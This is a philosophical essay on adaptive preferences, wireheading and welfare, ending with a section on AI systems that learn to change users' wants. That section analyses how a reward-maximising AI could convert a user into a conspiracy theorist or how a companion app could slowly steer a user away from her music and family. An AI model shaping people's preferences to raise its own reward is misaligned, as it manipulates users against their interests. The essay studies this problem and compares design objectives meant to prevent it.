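Colburn's own answer is that adaptation involves covert influence, which means that the person necessarily can't be aware of what explains her want. Hunger is different, because someone can know exactly why she wants lunch and still want it. The fox would presumably stop disdaining the grapes if he admitted that he disdains them only because they hang too high. This answer is an improvement, and it suggests that a friend could try telling Ruth what seems to have happened. If she is astonished and starts looking for her viola, the influence was covert. If she says she knows perfectly well that she stopped caring because everything fell apart, the result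 is less clear, since she may have known all along or worked it out after the want had gone.

### More frustrated and better off

Elster's main example against relying on satisfaction is the Industrial Revolution. With invented numbers for illustration, people want little before industrialisation, and their total satisfaction is 10. Afterwards they have more but want much more, and the total is 8. The old life was best by their old wants, but by their new wants the industrial life is better than the old one, and a still richer life would be better again. They might say that they were happier before the new things came along but would now be miserable without them.

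A utilitarian who can only compare rankings cannot say which life is better, because people's old and new wants give different rankings. One who adds up satisfaction has to recommend the old life. Elster finds this unacceptable. If satisfaction were all that counted, he says, we could solve social problems with tranquillisers. He thinks people's old wants were too small for them, and that release from such wants can be worth some unhappiness.

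Elster admits a gap in his argument. The new frustration might come from unrealistic hopes instead of larger aims, and a utilitarian could reasonably discount misery that rests on a mistake. The two causes are hard to separate in practice, because people who want something badly tend to overrate their chances of getting it. *The American Soldier*, a study of US troops in the Second World War, found that men in the branches with the best chances of promotion were more frustrated about promotion. The sociologist Robert Merton attributed this to inflated hopes. Elster suggests that the men may have been released from adaptive preferences, because promotion had become common and fair enough to be worth wanting. On either explanation, complaints rose with opportunities, so a fall in complaints is weak evidence that people are doing better.

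### Contented and deprived

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum used adaptation to argue against measuring poor people's welfare by how satisfied they are. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (Begon 2015) discusses Sen's best-known example, a 1944 health survey taken after the Great Bengal Famine. Only 2.5 per cent of widows described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 48.5 per cent of widowers. The widows were in fact more malnourished and had more of the related illnesses, so a government that relied on these answers would treat the men first when the women's need was greater.

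Nussbaum describes women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh who were badly malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They showed no anger about their situation until a government programme encouraged them to see it differently. She also describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln for years for less than men earned and didn't think of this as a wrong that anyone could put right.

The survey may not show that the widows wanted less. A widow who calls her health good may be comparing herself with other widows, or may never have known what being well fed is like. She could answer "good" and still want more food very much. The survey does show that self-reports can rank two groups in the wrong order, which is enough for Sen's argument, but it doesn't identify the psychological process behind the answers.

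Nussbaum thinks Elster is wrong about what makes an adapted want suspect. Most people once hoped to be a great singer or basketball player and gave up the idea without ever deciding to, and she thinks this is often a good thing. In her view, an adapted want is suspect because the person has come to prefer something she shouldn't. She supports this with educational videos made by SEWA, an Indian organisation of self-employed women, which encouraged viewers to see that they had more options. Nobody would have called it progress, she says, if the videos had taught women to hide in the house all day or to believe they were made for physical abuse. We approve of the videos because we already think self-respect and earning one's own living are good.

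Nussbaum's argument risks being circular. She wants her list of central capabilities (things every person should be able to do or be) to rest on agreement among people whose preferences are reliable, but she also counts a preference as unreliable if it rejects something on the list. Begon points out that the approach might then apply only to people who already accept it. Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum’s Adaptive Preferences*, complains that Nussbaum never gives a clear account of adaptive preferences, though the concept does much to motivate her work.

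The philosopher Serene Khader offers another explanation for the widows' acceptance of hunger. A woman who goes short of food so that her children can eat may care more about them than about herself, or may expect them to look after her when she is old. Given circumstances she can't change, her choice may be rational. Begon uses this to distinguish two criticisms that writers often confuse. A preference may be a poor guide to what is good for the person who has it, or to what others owe her. The widows' acceptance of hunger may be the best they can do for themselves and still give the government no reason to feed them less.

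### Three accounts of Ruth

Elster, Colburn and Khader would look for different things in Ruth's life. Elster would look at how she came to want so little. If she stopped wanting music without noticing, during years when she was miserable, he would give her contentment less weight than if she had deliberately decided to take up something else. But he would need to know a lot about several years of her inner life, which she may not remember accurately herself.

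Under an autonomy account, the test is whether Ruth's resulting wants are her own. Colburn applies this test to the influences on her. Terlazzo has proposed a version that sets requirements for the options a person had, but none for the option she ends up preferring. With this version, we could conclude that Ruth had too few decent options without implying that anything is wrong with quiet evenings, which other people choose from a wide range of alternatives. This avoids much of the disrespect in telling somebody that her preferences are defective. But Ruth has a job, a salary and a whole town to choose from, so her options may have been adequate throughout by any modest standard, and an account designed to guard against severe deprivation can easily miss someone who has only lost the things she loved.

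Khader ties the idea to basic flourishing, the minimum of a decent human life. Roughly, she treats a preference as suspect if it conflicts with basic flourishing, if the person formed it in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and if we can expect her to give it up once conditions improve. This fits the women in Andhra Pradesh well. Ruth is healthy, housed and safe. Losing nearly all close company may take her below the minimum, but losing the viola surely doesn't, because plenty of people flourish without playing anything. So Khader's account covers only part of what happened to Ruth. Khader wouldn't consider this a failure, since she wants to help development workers decide when to question poor people's choices, and a low threshold keeps them from meddling. But ordinary disappointment, the most common reason for giving something up, mostly falls outside her account.

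### In defence of adapting

Donald Bruckner argues that philosophers have condemned many perfectly good preferences because they resemble those of the fox in the fable of the sour grapes. For example, people grow up liking the food their families could get, and choose careers from the ones open to them. Bruckner thinks that such wants give people reasons to act just as other wants do, unless something defeats those reasons. To pick out the bad ones, he asks whether the person endorses the preference on reflection.

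If Ruth reflects on her life and is happy with it, Bruckner's test seems to give no grounds for objecting. He concedes that much depends on what counts as reflection. People can reflect and still endorse something irrational, and requiring full information about every alternative would be too demanding. He also resists the objection that a person who sets her aims very low to avoid frustration is wasting her life. Ruth is a hard case for him because, when she reflects, she relies on the musical tastes of someone who has stopped playing, and the adaptation may have shaped those tastes.

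Dale Dorsey goes further and calls the focus on adaptation a mistake. He takes no stand on whether the stock examples are troubling, but argues that if they are, it can't be because the preferences are adaptive. Comparing Ruth with another bookkeeper makes this plausible. The other woman never cared for music, has no brother and has always spent her evenings as Ruth does now, so nothing in her life shrank. If Ruth's present life is missing something important, so is the other woman's. If the other woman's life is fine, it is unclear why the same evenings should be worse for Ruth. One possible answer is that Ruth lost something she had cared about, and losing something may be bad in a way that merely lacking it isn't. But then the problem is the loss, which would have been there even if she had never adapted and had grieved for the rest of her life.

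Terlazzo offers a way to accept part of this. Once someone has adapted, she argues, the things she now wants may be better for her than the alternatives, on all the most widely defended theories of well-being. But adapting may still have been a bad prospect for her beforehand. In Ruth's case, pushing her to play the viola today might do her no good, even though a friend would have been right to drive her to an audition ten years ago.

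### Disability and the charge of adaptation

The dispute is sharpest over disability. Many disabled people say that they are happy and value being disabled, and others dismiss this testimony as adaptation. Elizabeth Barnes argues against the dismissal in *The Minority Body*, which covers only physical disability. In her *Precis of The Minority Body*, she sums up her view that disability by itself makes a life neither better nor worse, though it can do harm in particular lives and would still do some harm in a much more inclusive society.

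Barnes makes three replies to the charge that disabled people are content only because they have adapted to their circumstances, according to the review of *The Minority Body* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*. First, if having limited options made a person's contentment suspect, men's contentment would be suspect because they can't get pregnant. Second, on the Sen–Nussbaum view, a preference must also be for something worse to count as adaptive, and whether disability is worse is the question at issue. Third, disbelieving people because they belong to a stigmatised group wrongs them as sources of knowledge. The reviewers mostly agree with Barnes, but observe that her second reply also applies to her own argument. She relies heavily on disabled people's testimony, and she can't assume that their preferences aren't adaptive any more than her opponents can assume that they are.

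Marsh (2019), in *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ... " Reasoning?*, gets further by asking what people are testifying to. Someone deaf from birth knows better than anyone whether she is happy and whether she values being deaf. She is in a weaker position to say that she would have been no happier if she could hear, because she has never lived that life. The same limit applies to a hearing person who is certain he would be less happy deaf, and to Marsh, who can't really say whether he would have enjoyed being a lawyer in Australia.

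Marsh also warns sceptics that if ordinary psychological processes prevent disabled people from seeing how badly their lives are going, the same processes operate in everybody else, including the sceptics. People aren't clearly much happier than they were a century ago, despite longer lives and far greater wealth, and most recover fairly quickly from misfortunes. Sceptics who distrust only disabled people's contentment are therefore applying their reasoning selectively. Stramondo (2021), in *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability*, adds that neither autonomy-based nor well-being-based accounts of adaptive preferences would support a blanket claim that disabled people's judgments of their own lives are distorted.

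### How far satisfaction recovers

The sociologist Gary Albrecht and the anthropologist Patrick Devlieger wrote about a "disability paradox" in 1999, after interviewing 153 disabled people. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3 per cent said their quality of life was good or excellent, though most outsiders would have expected otherwise.

Popular accounts of adaptation often overstate it. In the study they usually cite, *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (1978), Philip Brickman and colleagues asked people how happy they were on a scale from 0 to 5. The average was 4.00 for 22 lottery winners, 3.82 for 22 comparison subjects and 2.96 for 29 people paralysed in accidents. The accident victims were above the middle of the scale, which surprised many readers, but they were clearly less happy than the others. The researchers questioned each group only once, so they couldn't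 measure how far anyone had recovered.

Richard Lucas could compare people before and after they became disabled because he used two large national panels that had questioned the same people year after year. One panel included 679 people who had become disabled, with an average of about seven years of answers on either side of the event. Life satisfaction fell by a moderate to large amount (0.40 to 1.27 standard deviations across the analyses of both panels) and recovered little afterwards. These are averages, and some people did much better. But they count against the idea that people adapt to almost anything, and therefore also against the suspicion that a disabled person who says she is happy must be happy because of automatic adaptation.

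Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues surveyed people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed and often communicate by blinking. Respondents rated their lives on a scale from the worst period they had ever known to the best period before the illness. Of the 65 people who gave usable answers, 47 called themselves happy. The researchers had approached 168 people, and the happier ones may have been more willing to reply. In the same survey, as Marsh notes, 58 per cent said they wouldn't want doctors to resuscitate them after a cardiac arrest. The two results are compatible, because a person can be content with their life and not want it prolonged by force. Someone who saw only the happiness scores would have missed the second result, which bears directly on how to treat these patients.

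A high satisfaction score is good evidence that someone feels well and isn't longing for a different life, but it doesn't show why. After a loss, her satisfaction may recover because she stopped wanting what she lost, found another way to get it, or discovered something else worth having. One of Marsh's examples is a deaf person who misses hearing the voices of people she loves, but has a deaf community she would otherwise never have joined. Ruth might score just as high without having found anything comparable.

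### Wisdom or loss

Elster opens the chapter on adaptation in *Sour Grapes* with La Fontaine's poem about the fox and the grapes, which ends with the question of whether the fox did better than to complain. Beneath it he prints the prayer Alcoholics Anonymous uses, for serenity to accept what can't be changed, courage to change what can, and wisdom to know the difference. He also quotes the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm, who thinks the fox's remark would be good Buddhism if it didn't depend on an illusion about the grapes.

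Suppose arthritis had stiffened Ruth's left hand. She mourns the viola for two years, gradually thinks of it less, and one day realises she no longer minds. She never planned this, and it happened without her noticing, as Elster describes. Most people would say she had come to terms with her loss. In the original story, her hands are fine and her friends have moved away. The want fades just as fast and by the same process, but many people would say she has let part of her life go. The two stories differ in whether she could have gone on playing and in how much playing was worth to her, and only the first difference concerns the history of her wants.

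Deliberately changing one's wants doesn't settle the matter either. A lonely man might study the Stoics, train himself to stop wanting company, and succeed. He would easily pass Elster's tests, but his sister could still think it a terrible waste.

Elster concludes that "ethics needs history", since two people with identical wants may have acquired them very differently. History can show which options closed, whether the person knew what was happening to her, and whether she gave up more than she had to. It can also suggest an experiment, such as inviting Ruth if a new quartet starts up in her town. If she goes and loves it, she had adapted, and nobody had to overrule her to find out. If she says no, she may have outgrown the viola, or she may have been away from it too long for the invitation to appeal to her, and her friends will have to decide how concerned to be for her.

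## Contentment produced by changing the person

Ruth lost interest in the viola because her circumstances changed. Nobody was trying to change her wants. But anyone whose job is to satisfy a person can either change the world to fit her wants or change her until she is satisfied with the world. Changing her may be far easier. Someone with access to her brain could produce the satisfaction directly, and someone who had her attention every day for a few years could work on changing what she wants.

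### A misplaced electrode

The direct method is to produce pleasure or satisfaction by acting on the brain, or on whatever measures reward, while leaving the rest of life as it was. Writers on ethics and AI call this wireheading, after the wire in the brain. Experiments on it began by accident in 1953, when James Olds, a psychologist at McGill University in Montreal, was aiming electrodes at a part of the rat's midbrain involved in sleep and missed in one animal. According to *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, nobody definitively established where the electrode's tip had gone, though an X-ray suggested that it was in or near the septal area, deep in the forebrain.

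Thompson (1999), in *James Olds*, reprints Olds's description of what followed. Olds put the rat in a large box and gave its brain a mild shock whenever it went to corner A. It kept going back there. By the second day he could steer it almost anywhere in the box by giving it a small shock for each step in the right direction. He then gave it no food for 24 hours and put it on a T-shaped platform with mash at the end of each arm. It could get a shock halfway along the right arm. The rat learned to go to that spot and always stopped there without going on to the food.

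Next, Olds let rats stimulate themselves by pressing a lever. The first one pressed about once every five seconds. When he turned off the current after half an hour, it pressed about seven more times and went to sleep, but a single shock it hadn't pressed for started it pressing again. In later experiments, rats with electrodes in parts of the hypothalamus pressed 2,000 times an hour. Olds also showed that rats would learn a maze to reach the stimulation, much as hungry rats learn one to reach food. This was his answer to sceptics who suggested that the current simply forced the movement, like a seizure.

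Olds and Milner (1954) used a cautious term for their discovery in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*. "Reinforcement" refers only to what makes an animal repeat an action. Olds also described the rate of lever pressing as a measure of the animal's "desire". But by 1956 he was writing about "pleasure centers in the brain", a phrase that caught on. The step from desire to pleasure must have seemed too small to need an argument.

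### Patients with a button

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist in New Orleans, implanted electrodes in psychiatric patients in the 1950s and 1960s and gave some of them buttons to press. The best known of these patients is a depressed, suicidal man of 24 whom Heath called B-19. Heath hoped to change B-19's sexual orientation, an aim that psychiatrists now recognise as unethical. Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain* reports that B-19 pressed the button about 1,500 times in one three-hour session and protested vigorously when it ended. Heath wrote that the current made him feel pleasure, alertness and warmth.

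*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman who was treated for chronic pain with an electrode in the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. The electrode also gave her erotic sensations, which were strongest when she ran it continuously at three-quarters of full power, often with short bursts at the maximum. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) excerpts the case report. At her worst, she stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and hygiene, and developed a chronic ulcer. She continued despite several episodes of abnormally fast heartbeat. When researchers tested her during stimulation, she had weakness and loss of feeling on her left side, and her verbal abilities deteriorated.

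We can see that things had gone badly for her without a theory of welfare, because the stimulator was harming her body and keeping her from her family. A wirehead is a harder case for the short list of prohibitions if she is healthy, bought the device herself and has no dependents. To judge that life, we first need to know whether she is enjoying it.

### Wanting without liking

Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, doubts that most of these subjects were. He distinguishes wanting, the drive to seek something, from liking, the pleasure of having it, though the two usually go together. He measures liking in an animal by watching its face. Human babies, apes and rats all lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones.

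*Pleasure systems in the brain* (Berridge and Kringelbach, 2015) reviews experiments that distinguish wanting something from liking it. Many concern dopamine, a chemical messenger that some neuroscientists once believed to be the source of pleasure. Researchers destroyed nearly all the dopamine neurons in some rats' reward pathways, leaving about 1 per cent of the normal dopamine, and the rats still licked their lips at sugar as much as before. People with Parkinson's disease, who have also lost much of their dopamine, rate sweet tastes just as pleasant as other people do. Mutant mice with unusually high dopamine run harder for a sweet reward but show no more signs of liking it than normal mice do.

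Berridge and Elliot Valenstein ran the most relevant experiment in 1991. They stimulated the lateral hypothalamus, a site where rats will work hard to receive current. This made the rats eat at least four times as much as normal. If food had become more delicious, they should have licked their lips more at a sweet taste, but they didn't. If anything, they made more of the faces rats make at bitter tastes.

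Patients' reports suggest a similar split between wanting and liking in people. Some Parkinson's patients on high doses of drugs that mimic dopamine begin to gamble, shop or use pornography compulsively, and they typically don't describe this as intensely pleasurable. In 2008 Thomas Schlaepfer and colleagues stimulated the nucleus accumbens, part of the same reward pathway, in people with depression. They saw no sign of liking, and the patients usually couldn't tell whether the current was on. But one man remarked that he was in Cologne and had never seen the cathedral, and he visited it the next day. A woman said she wanted to take up bowling again, which she had loved twelve years earlier, before she became depressed.

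Berridge and Kringelbach point out that Heath never quoted B-19 as saying that the stimulation felt good, and that the current made him want more sex instead of replacing it. Heath had already concluded in his 1963 report on two other patients, *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, that people will press the button at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. Berridge and Kringelbach call wanting without liking a "sham reward". They think even the person pressing the button may mistake eager anticipation for enjoyment, so asking them isn't a perfect check. The feeling can also turn unpleasant while the drive remains.

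The evidence is stronger for the general distinction than for any particular patient. The 1991 experiment showed that current didn't improve the taste of sugar, but the current might still have produced a pleasure of its own, as Berridge and Kringelbach acknowledge. The absence of a quotation in Heath's notes proves little about what B-19 felt. The 1986 report describes the woman's response as "pleasurable", although the pleasure may not account for how compulsively she sought it. Berridge and Kringelbach leave open whether some electrodes cause real pleasure, and accept that some relieve pain or distress. Olds himself had become less sure by his last publication, in 1977, which treated it as an open question whether the rewarding sites had anything in common that the word "pleasure" would describe.

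Producing real pleasure seems to be harder than producing a craving. Berridge and Kringelbach's *Building a neuroscience of pleasure and well-being* describes a few small "hotspots" in the rat brain, each about a cubic millimetre, where a droplet of an opioid drug makes the animal like sugar more. The hotspots have to act together, and suppressing one can cancel the effect of stimulating another. So a crude wire in the brain is more likely to make somebody want more current than to make her happy. But the same research shows roughly where a better device would have to act.

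### Which of the two to serve

In *Are wireheads happy?*, the blogger Yvain drew out the consequences for anyone who wants to help people. He doesn't especially like Pringles and rarely thinks of them, but after eating one he badly wants a second, though the first tasted no better than he expected. Olds's rat was in a similar position when a single free shock started it pressing again. Yvain also can't get himself to do some things he enjoys. He loved every minute of writing a novel but never got past the second chapter.

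Many economists infer what people value from what they choose. If someone says she loves her family but works late to buy gadgets, they conclude that she prefers the gadgets. Yvain suggests that she may enjoy her family more but be more strongly driven to work and shop. A helper who goes only by what she wants will give her things she doesn't enjoy, while one who goes only by what she likes may end up doing something close to wireheading, but stimulating a different part of the brain. A commenter who knew the research on happiness said she would still rather have what she wanted than what would make her happy, because the happiest life, full of long walks and peaceful hobbies, didn't sound like fun.

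The main danger with a system that learns from behaviour is that it will make people want things more without enjoying them more. A button press, like a click, is evidence that somebody wants something. Researchers have since begun to measure wanting and liking separately in chatbot users. Most theories of welfare agree that a life of craving without enjoyment is a bad one. A hedonist would say it contains no pleasure, and an objective-list theorist would say it contains little else of value. Only the simple desire theory implies that every press is a benefit, as is each dose of Parfit's pleasureless drug.

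### When a person's wants are among the things an AI can change

Changing what somebody wants doesn't require a wire. In the changed-wants version of Ruth's life, the companion she signed up for only talks to her and makes suggestions. The way engineers describe such a system's task helps explain why it might change her wants without anyone telling it to.

The usual model of an AI's decisions is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has four parts: the states the world can be in, the actions the AI can take, a rule giving the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function that scores every step. The AI looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score. If the scores stand for what a person wants, using this model means assuming that her wants never change.

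Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Their Dynamic Reward MDP adds a set of cognitive states the person could be in, each covering anything that affects how she judges things, such as her wants, beliefs and moods. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, so the same event can score well in one and badly in another. The transition rule now gives the probabilities for her next cognitive state as well as for the next state of the world, and both can depend on what the AI does. Carroll and colleagues call the problem "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best by every reward function she could come to have.

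The main example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the AI shows him some anyway, he scores that step at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later showing at +100. The total is zero after two steps and positive from the third. An AI that adds up the scores Bob gives at each moment will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. It will do this without any hostility to Bob or special interest in conspiracies, because his opinions are just another part of the environment that affects the total.

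Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for simple, deterministic cases with two cognitive states and a change that can't be undone. If the best average score available after the change is higher than the best available without it, an AI that maximises scores as the person gives them will bring about the change, provided it plans far enough ahead. Over a long enough future, the higher scores outweigh any fixed loss in score from making the change.

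Making the AI short-sighted helps only with some kinds of influence. An AI that plans two steps ahead gains nothing by converting Bob. But clickbait is rewarded within one step and reduces the user's trust later, so a short-sighted AI will serve it, while one that plans further ahead may learn to avoid it.

### Four scores for Ruth

Ruth's companion can leave her wants alone and help with her music, her brother and her savings, or it can shift her wants towards evenings spent with it. To compare these two lives, we can give each one two invented scores, one based on her old wants and the other on her new ones.

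| | By her old wants | By her new wants |
|---|---|---|
| Her wants are left alone | 6 | 2 |
| Her wants are shifted | 1 | 10 |

If the companion maximises satisfaction of whatever wants Ruth holds, it compares the 6 she would report if left alone with the 10 she would report after the shift, and it shifts her wants. If it goes by her original wants, it compares 6 with 1 and leaves them alone. If it may act only when one life scores higher by both sets of wants, it gets no verdict, because the life without the shift scores higher by her old wants, 6 to 1, and the life with it scores higher by her new wants, 10 to 2.

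Of these comparisons, only the one between 10 and 6 uses scores from two different sets of wants. It assumes that a point means the same in both sets, so that Ruth's wish for a quiet evening with her companion and her earlier wish to build violas can be measured on the same scale. The companion's ratings would not show if this assumption were false, because both kinds of user rate it out of five stars.

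Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that designers might give an AI. Assuming that Ruth's wants would have stayed the same without the companion, applying the objectives to her case gives these results.

| Objective | What the AI maximises | Result for Ruth | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Scores by the wants held at each moment | Shift | Often rewards the AI for changing people |
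| Final reward | Scores by the wants held at the end | Shift | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | Scores by the wants held at the start | Leave alone | Can lock in old wants, or satisfy them and make the person miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | Scores by the wants she would have had without the AI | Leave alone | Gives up on helping her wants improve, and can still lead to bad influence |
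| Constrained real-time reward | Momentary scores, with her wants developing as they would have without the AI | Leave alone | May stop the AI from doing much at all |
| Myopic reward | The score of the next step only | Depends on whether the first step pleases her | Permits quick forms of influence and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged reward | Scores by one set of wants that the designer has declared correct | Depends on which set | Someone has to decide which wants are correct |
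| ParetoUD | Improvements that no possible set of her wants rates below inaction | Leave alone | Often permits only inaction |

ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability") is their own proposal. It breaks the tie in Ruth's case by treating inaction as the default. A policy is acceptable only if it is at least as good as the AI doing nothing, judged by every set of wants she could come to have. Among acceptable policies, the AI picks one that can't be improved for some of those wants without making things worse for others. This protects Ruth's old wants, but it would also block any help for Bob the conspiracy theorist that he would resent and his former self would welcome.

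An AI that stays loyal to a person's original wants can still make his life worse. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit about Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet even if it won't make him happy. An AI faithful to that ambition encourages him until he becomes one. He finds that he hates it, but the AI keeps encouraging him because his original self would have wanted it to. In serving his original wants, the AI has changed what he wants and made him miserable. A therapy chatbot with the same objective might encourage a patient's unhealthy ways of thinking because he endorsed them when it first learned his wants.

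### The same numbers with a different story

Carroll and colleagues think that more mathematics sometimes can't identify which of these objectives is right, because changing the story around a problem can reverse people's judgments while the formal structure stays the same. For example, without treatment, a compulsive gambler's life might score 6 by his gambling wants and 2 by the wants he would have after recovering. With treatment, it might score 1 by his gambling wants and 10 by the wants he would have after recovering. These are the same numbers as in Ruth's case, and most people would want him treated.

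One difference is that many gamblers wish they didn't want to gamble, while Ruth had no wish to stop liking the viola. The Dynamic Reward MDP can express a want about one's own wants only indirectly, which Carroll and colleagues list as a limitation. Representing such wants directly would help with the gambler who is trying to stop, but not with one who is perfectly happy gambling.

Schlaepfer's bowling patient is a real example of a change that seems welcome. Her doctors stimulated her brain through an implanted electrode, and she wanted to go bowling again, something she had lost to depression. A ban on altering people's wants by brain stimulation would have prevented this. We approve of the change because she used to love bowling, or because an evening out with other people seems better for her than an evening of depression. The first reason refers to her own past, and the second to a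 view about what is good for people. Neither reason comes from a list of acts that almost everybody forbids.

Carroll and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by another route. A designer can either have the AI act only when its help is unambiguous, which will often mean doing nothing, or decide which kinds of influence are acceptable and risk being wrong. They remain fairly hopeful, since people manage to help friends whose wants are changing without any general theory. Their toy examples have known reward functions and a clear meaning for "doing nothing". They point out that these simplifications make the result more worrying, because the conflict remains even when the AI knows everything about what the person wants and will want.

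### Wants with no untouched version

It is hard to give "doing nothing" such a clear meaning outside the examples. A companion that somebody talks to every day can't compare its influence with a life in which it stayed silent, because she signed up to be talked to. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, go further and argue that a person's wants aren't fully formed before she deals with the things around her. They draw on decades of research in psychology, economics and sociology to make three claims.

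People's preferences come in layers: momentary urges, practical goals, a longer-lasting sense of who one is, and abstract values such as security or benevolence. Every layer changes over a lifetime, with hunger or stress, or because of a person's own choices. In experiments, people often come to value an option more after choosing it, particularly if they had no strong preference beforehand. People also construct preferences through interaction with other people, tools and institutions. Even asking about a preference can affect it. People view a medical treatment more favourably when a doctor tells them how many patients survive than when the doctor tells them how many die, though the odds are the same.

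If this is right, an AI can't simply find out what someone wants and then serve it, because both steps help form the want. Kanwal and Tran therefore propose treating alignment as a control problem over how a person's preferences develop. They want AI to keep that development coherent, endorsed on reflection, based on accurate beliefs and free of manipulation. When it is unclear what people want, they want AI to leave them more capable.

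The layers help describe what happens to Ruth. In any week, the companion satisfies her momentary urges and practical goals very well. Over three years, she stops being a viola player and, for most purposes, a sister. Someone looking only at the top layer would see that the companion served her well, but not that she had changed in these ways.

The standards are less help here. Ruth's new preferences are coherent, she endorses them on reflection, and she has no false beliefs about the companion. It never manipulated her by tricking her, and it told her in advance that her tastes might shift. That leaves the standard about making people more capable, and we can't say whether she has lost any capabilities that matter without judging which ones do. Kanwal and Tran also note that schools, public health campaigns and moral education shape people's preferences on purpose, and that many institutions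 consider this a responsibility. They are right that influence itself can't be the objection. But a school decides what to teach based on some idea of what is worth learning, and their framework needs a source for that idea.

### Lasting pleasure and no regrets

Suppose that in the changed-wants version of her life, Ruth is neither secretly miserable nor hooked on something she doesn't enjoy, since either would make that life easier to condemn. The companion has found a way to make her like her evenings as well as want them. Her pleasure is real and doesn't wear off, she is healthy, and her brother has moved on to other interests. Asked to compare her life with the old one, she says she is grateful for the change and would make it again.

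Jeff Kaufman argues in *Wireheading, Hedons, Preferences* (2012) that it is hard to say what is wrong with such pleasure. He accepts that the early experiments may have stimulated desire instead, but thinks it reasonable to assume that somebody will learn to stimulate pleasure. He suggests that we may look down on artificial joy only because drugs usually ruin people's lives. If joy happens in the brain, a device that produces it directly could supply more of it, and in a purer form, than music or friends do. He imagines wireheading as a retirement plan, in which people save up and then spend their remaining years in euphoria while someone else looks after their bodies.

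A defender of Ruth's new life can add that nobody is left with a complaint, because Ruth herself stopped loving the viola. A child who longs to drive a train can likewise grow into an adult who has no such longing, and we don't regret that change. On this view, people who insist that Ruth has lost something are judging her by wants she no longer has, and perhaps by wants of their own.

This argument leads to a conclusion most people can't accept. Kaufman sees that if happiness is all that counts, it hardly matters whether a person wants to be wired up. A government could forcibly wire up the last few holdouts at the age of thirty and count the result as a benefit to them, even after allowing for how upset everyone else would be. He finds the idea repellent. The ban on coercion would rule out the government's programme, but it would still permit the paid retirement plan, and we still wouldn't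 know whether the holdouts had been made better or worse off.

Kaufman considers giving weight to people's preferences instead. But a parent should refuse a small child who badly wants a glowing coal, and harming a fetus seems wrong even though it doesn't prefer anything yet. So future preferences have to count for something. However, a holdout who now hates the idea of a wire will want very strongly to keep it after trying it, and if that future preference counts, the objection to the wire disappears again. Kaufman ends up unsure, but leans towards happiness.

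### Whether new wants can pay for old ones

The philosopher Richard Arneson described a version of the problem that involves no wires or government. In it, he is married to Sam, has friends and family he cares about, and is devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. Someone offers him a pill that will painlessly remove all these desires and leave him wanting only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. His life would contain more satisfaction overall. The experience machine is no guide here, because the pill creates no illusion and he would really get what he wanted.

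John Rawls objected that theories recommending such exchanges turn us into what he called "bare persons", ready to abandon any attachment or loyalty if doing so raises the total. Someone who would trade Sam for a better score may not have been attached to Sam in the usual sense. This describes well what is unattractive about the trade, but a convinced hedonist can answer that such attachment is sometimes bad for us.

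A more careful reply is that people often misjudge their own good, and that Arneson may be doing so when he refuses the pill. He might be neglecting his future self, as people do when they smoke or fail to save. But the smoker will want healthy lungs at seventy whether or not he thinks about it now, so he is neglecting a desire he will have. Arneson will desire sermons only if he takes the pill, so he doesn't neglect any future desire for them by refusing it.

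Some philosophers base a view of welfare on this difference, usually called a preference-affecting view. They hold that we have reason to satisfy the wants that people have, or will have anyway, but no reason to create new wants just to satisfy them. The view adapts Jan Narveson's 1973 slogan about population, that we are in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. It also explains what is odd about Parfit's drug, which leaves people no better off than if they had never wanted it.

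On this view, the 10 in Ruth's table doesn't count as a gain that could offset a loss, because it measures the satisfaction of wants that the companion would have to create. The fall from 6 to 1 does count, because her old wants exist and will go unsatisfied. So the shift is bad for her even if music is no better than television and a person is no better company than a machine, which makes the view attractive to anyone who hopes to condemn the outcome without judging people's wants.

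If changing Ruth were good for her and wrong only without her proper consent, the rule against it would be a rule against giving her a benefit, and it would be puzzling why we should protect her from getting the same benefit by accident. If lives with such different wants couldn't be compared at all, we should be neither glad nor sad for a friend who swallowed the pill by mistake, but most people would surely be sad for him. There are also good practical reasons for insisting on consent, since people will stop trusting anyone they expect to rewrite their wants. These reasons explain why such changes are usually a bad idea, but they don't apply when everything turns out well.

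The preference-affecting view has its own problems. A teacher who gives a bored child a lifelong love of music has created a want and helped to satisfy it, but the strict version of the view implies that this love is no benefit in itself. Defenders can say that the child already wanted something interesting to do, or would want it later anyway, though this seems to leave out much of what the teacher gave him. A compromise would give new wants some weight, so that a shift is good if the gain is large enough. We would then have to decide how large the gain must be, and a companion that could raise Ruth's 10 to 50 might meet that threshold.

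The view is also awkward after the shift has happened. Judged by Ruth's new wants, a return to her old life rates a 2. Unless wants she no longer holds still count, the same principle that required the companion to leave her alone now requires her friends to do so. Her endorsement is part of the difficulty because it comes from the wants the companion gave her. How much weight to give it, or her consent at the start, depends on which of her standards should decide.

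The AI companion changes Ruth's wants through small suggestions rather than a pill. On a rainy Thursday when she is tired, it suggests staying in, which suits the wants she has that evening. A week later she is slightly less keen on rehearsals and slightly more used to its company, so another evening in suits her slightly better than before. If the AI checks each suggestion against the wants she has at the time, every one may pass, and after three years she will have reached a life she would have refused if offered it all at once.

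## Feeds that maximise engagement

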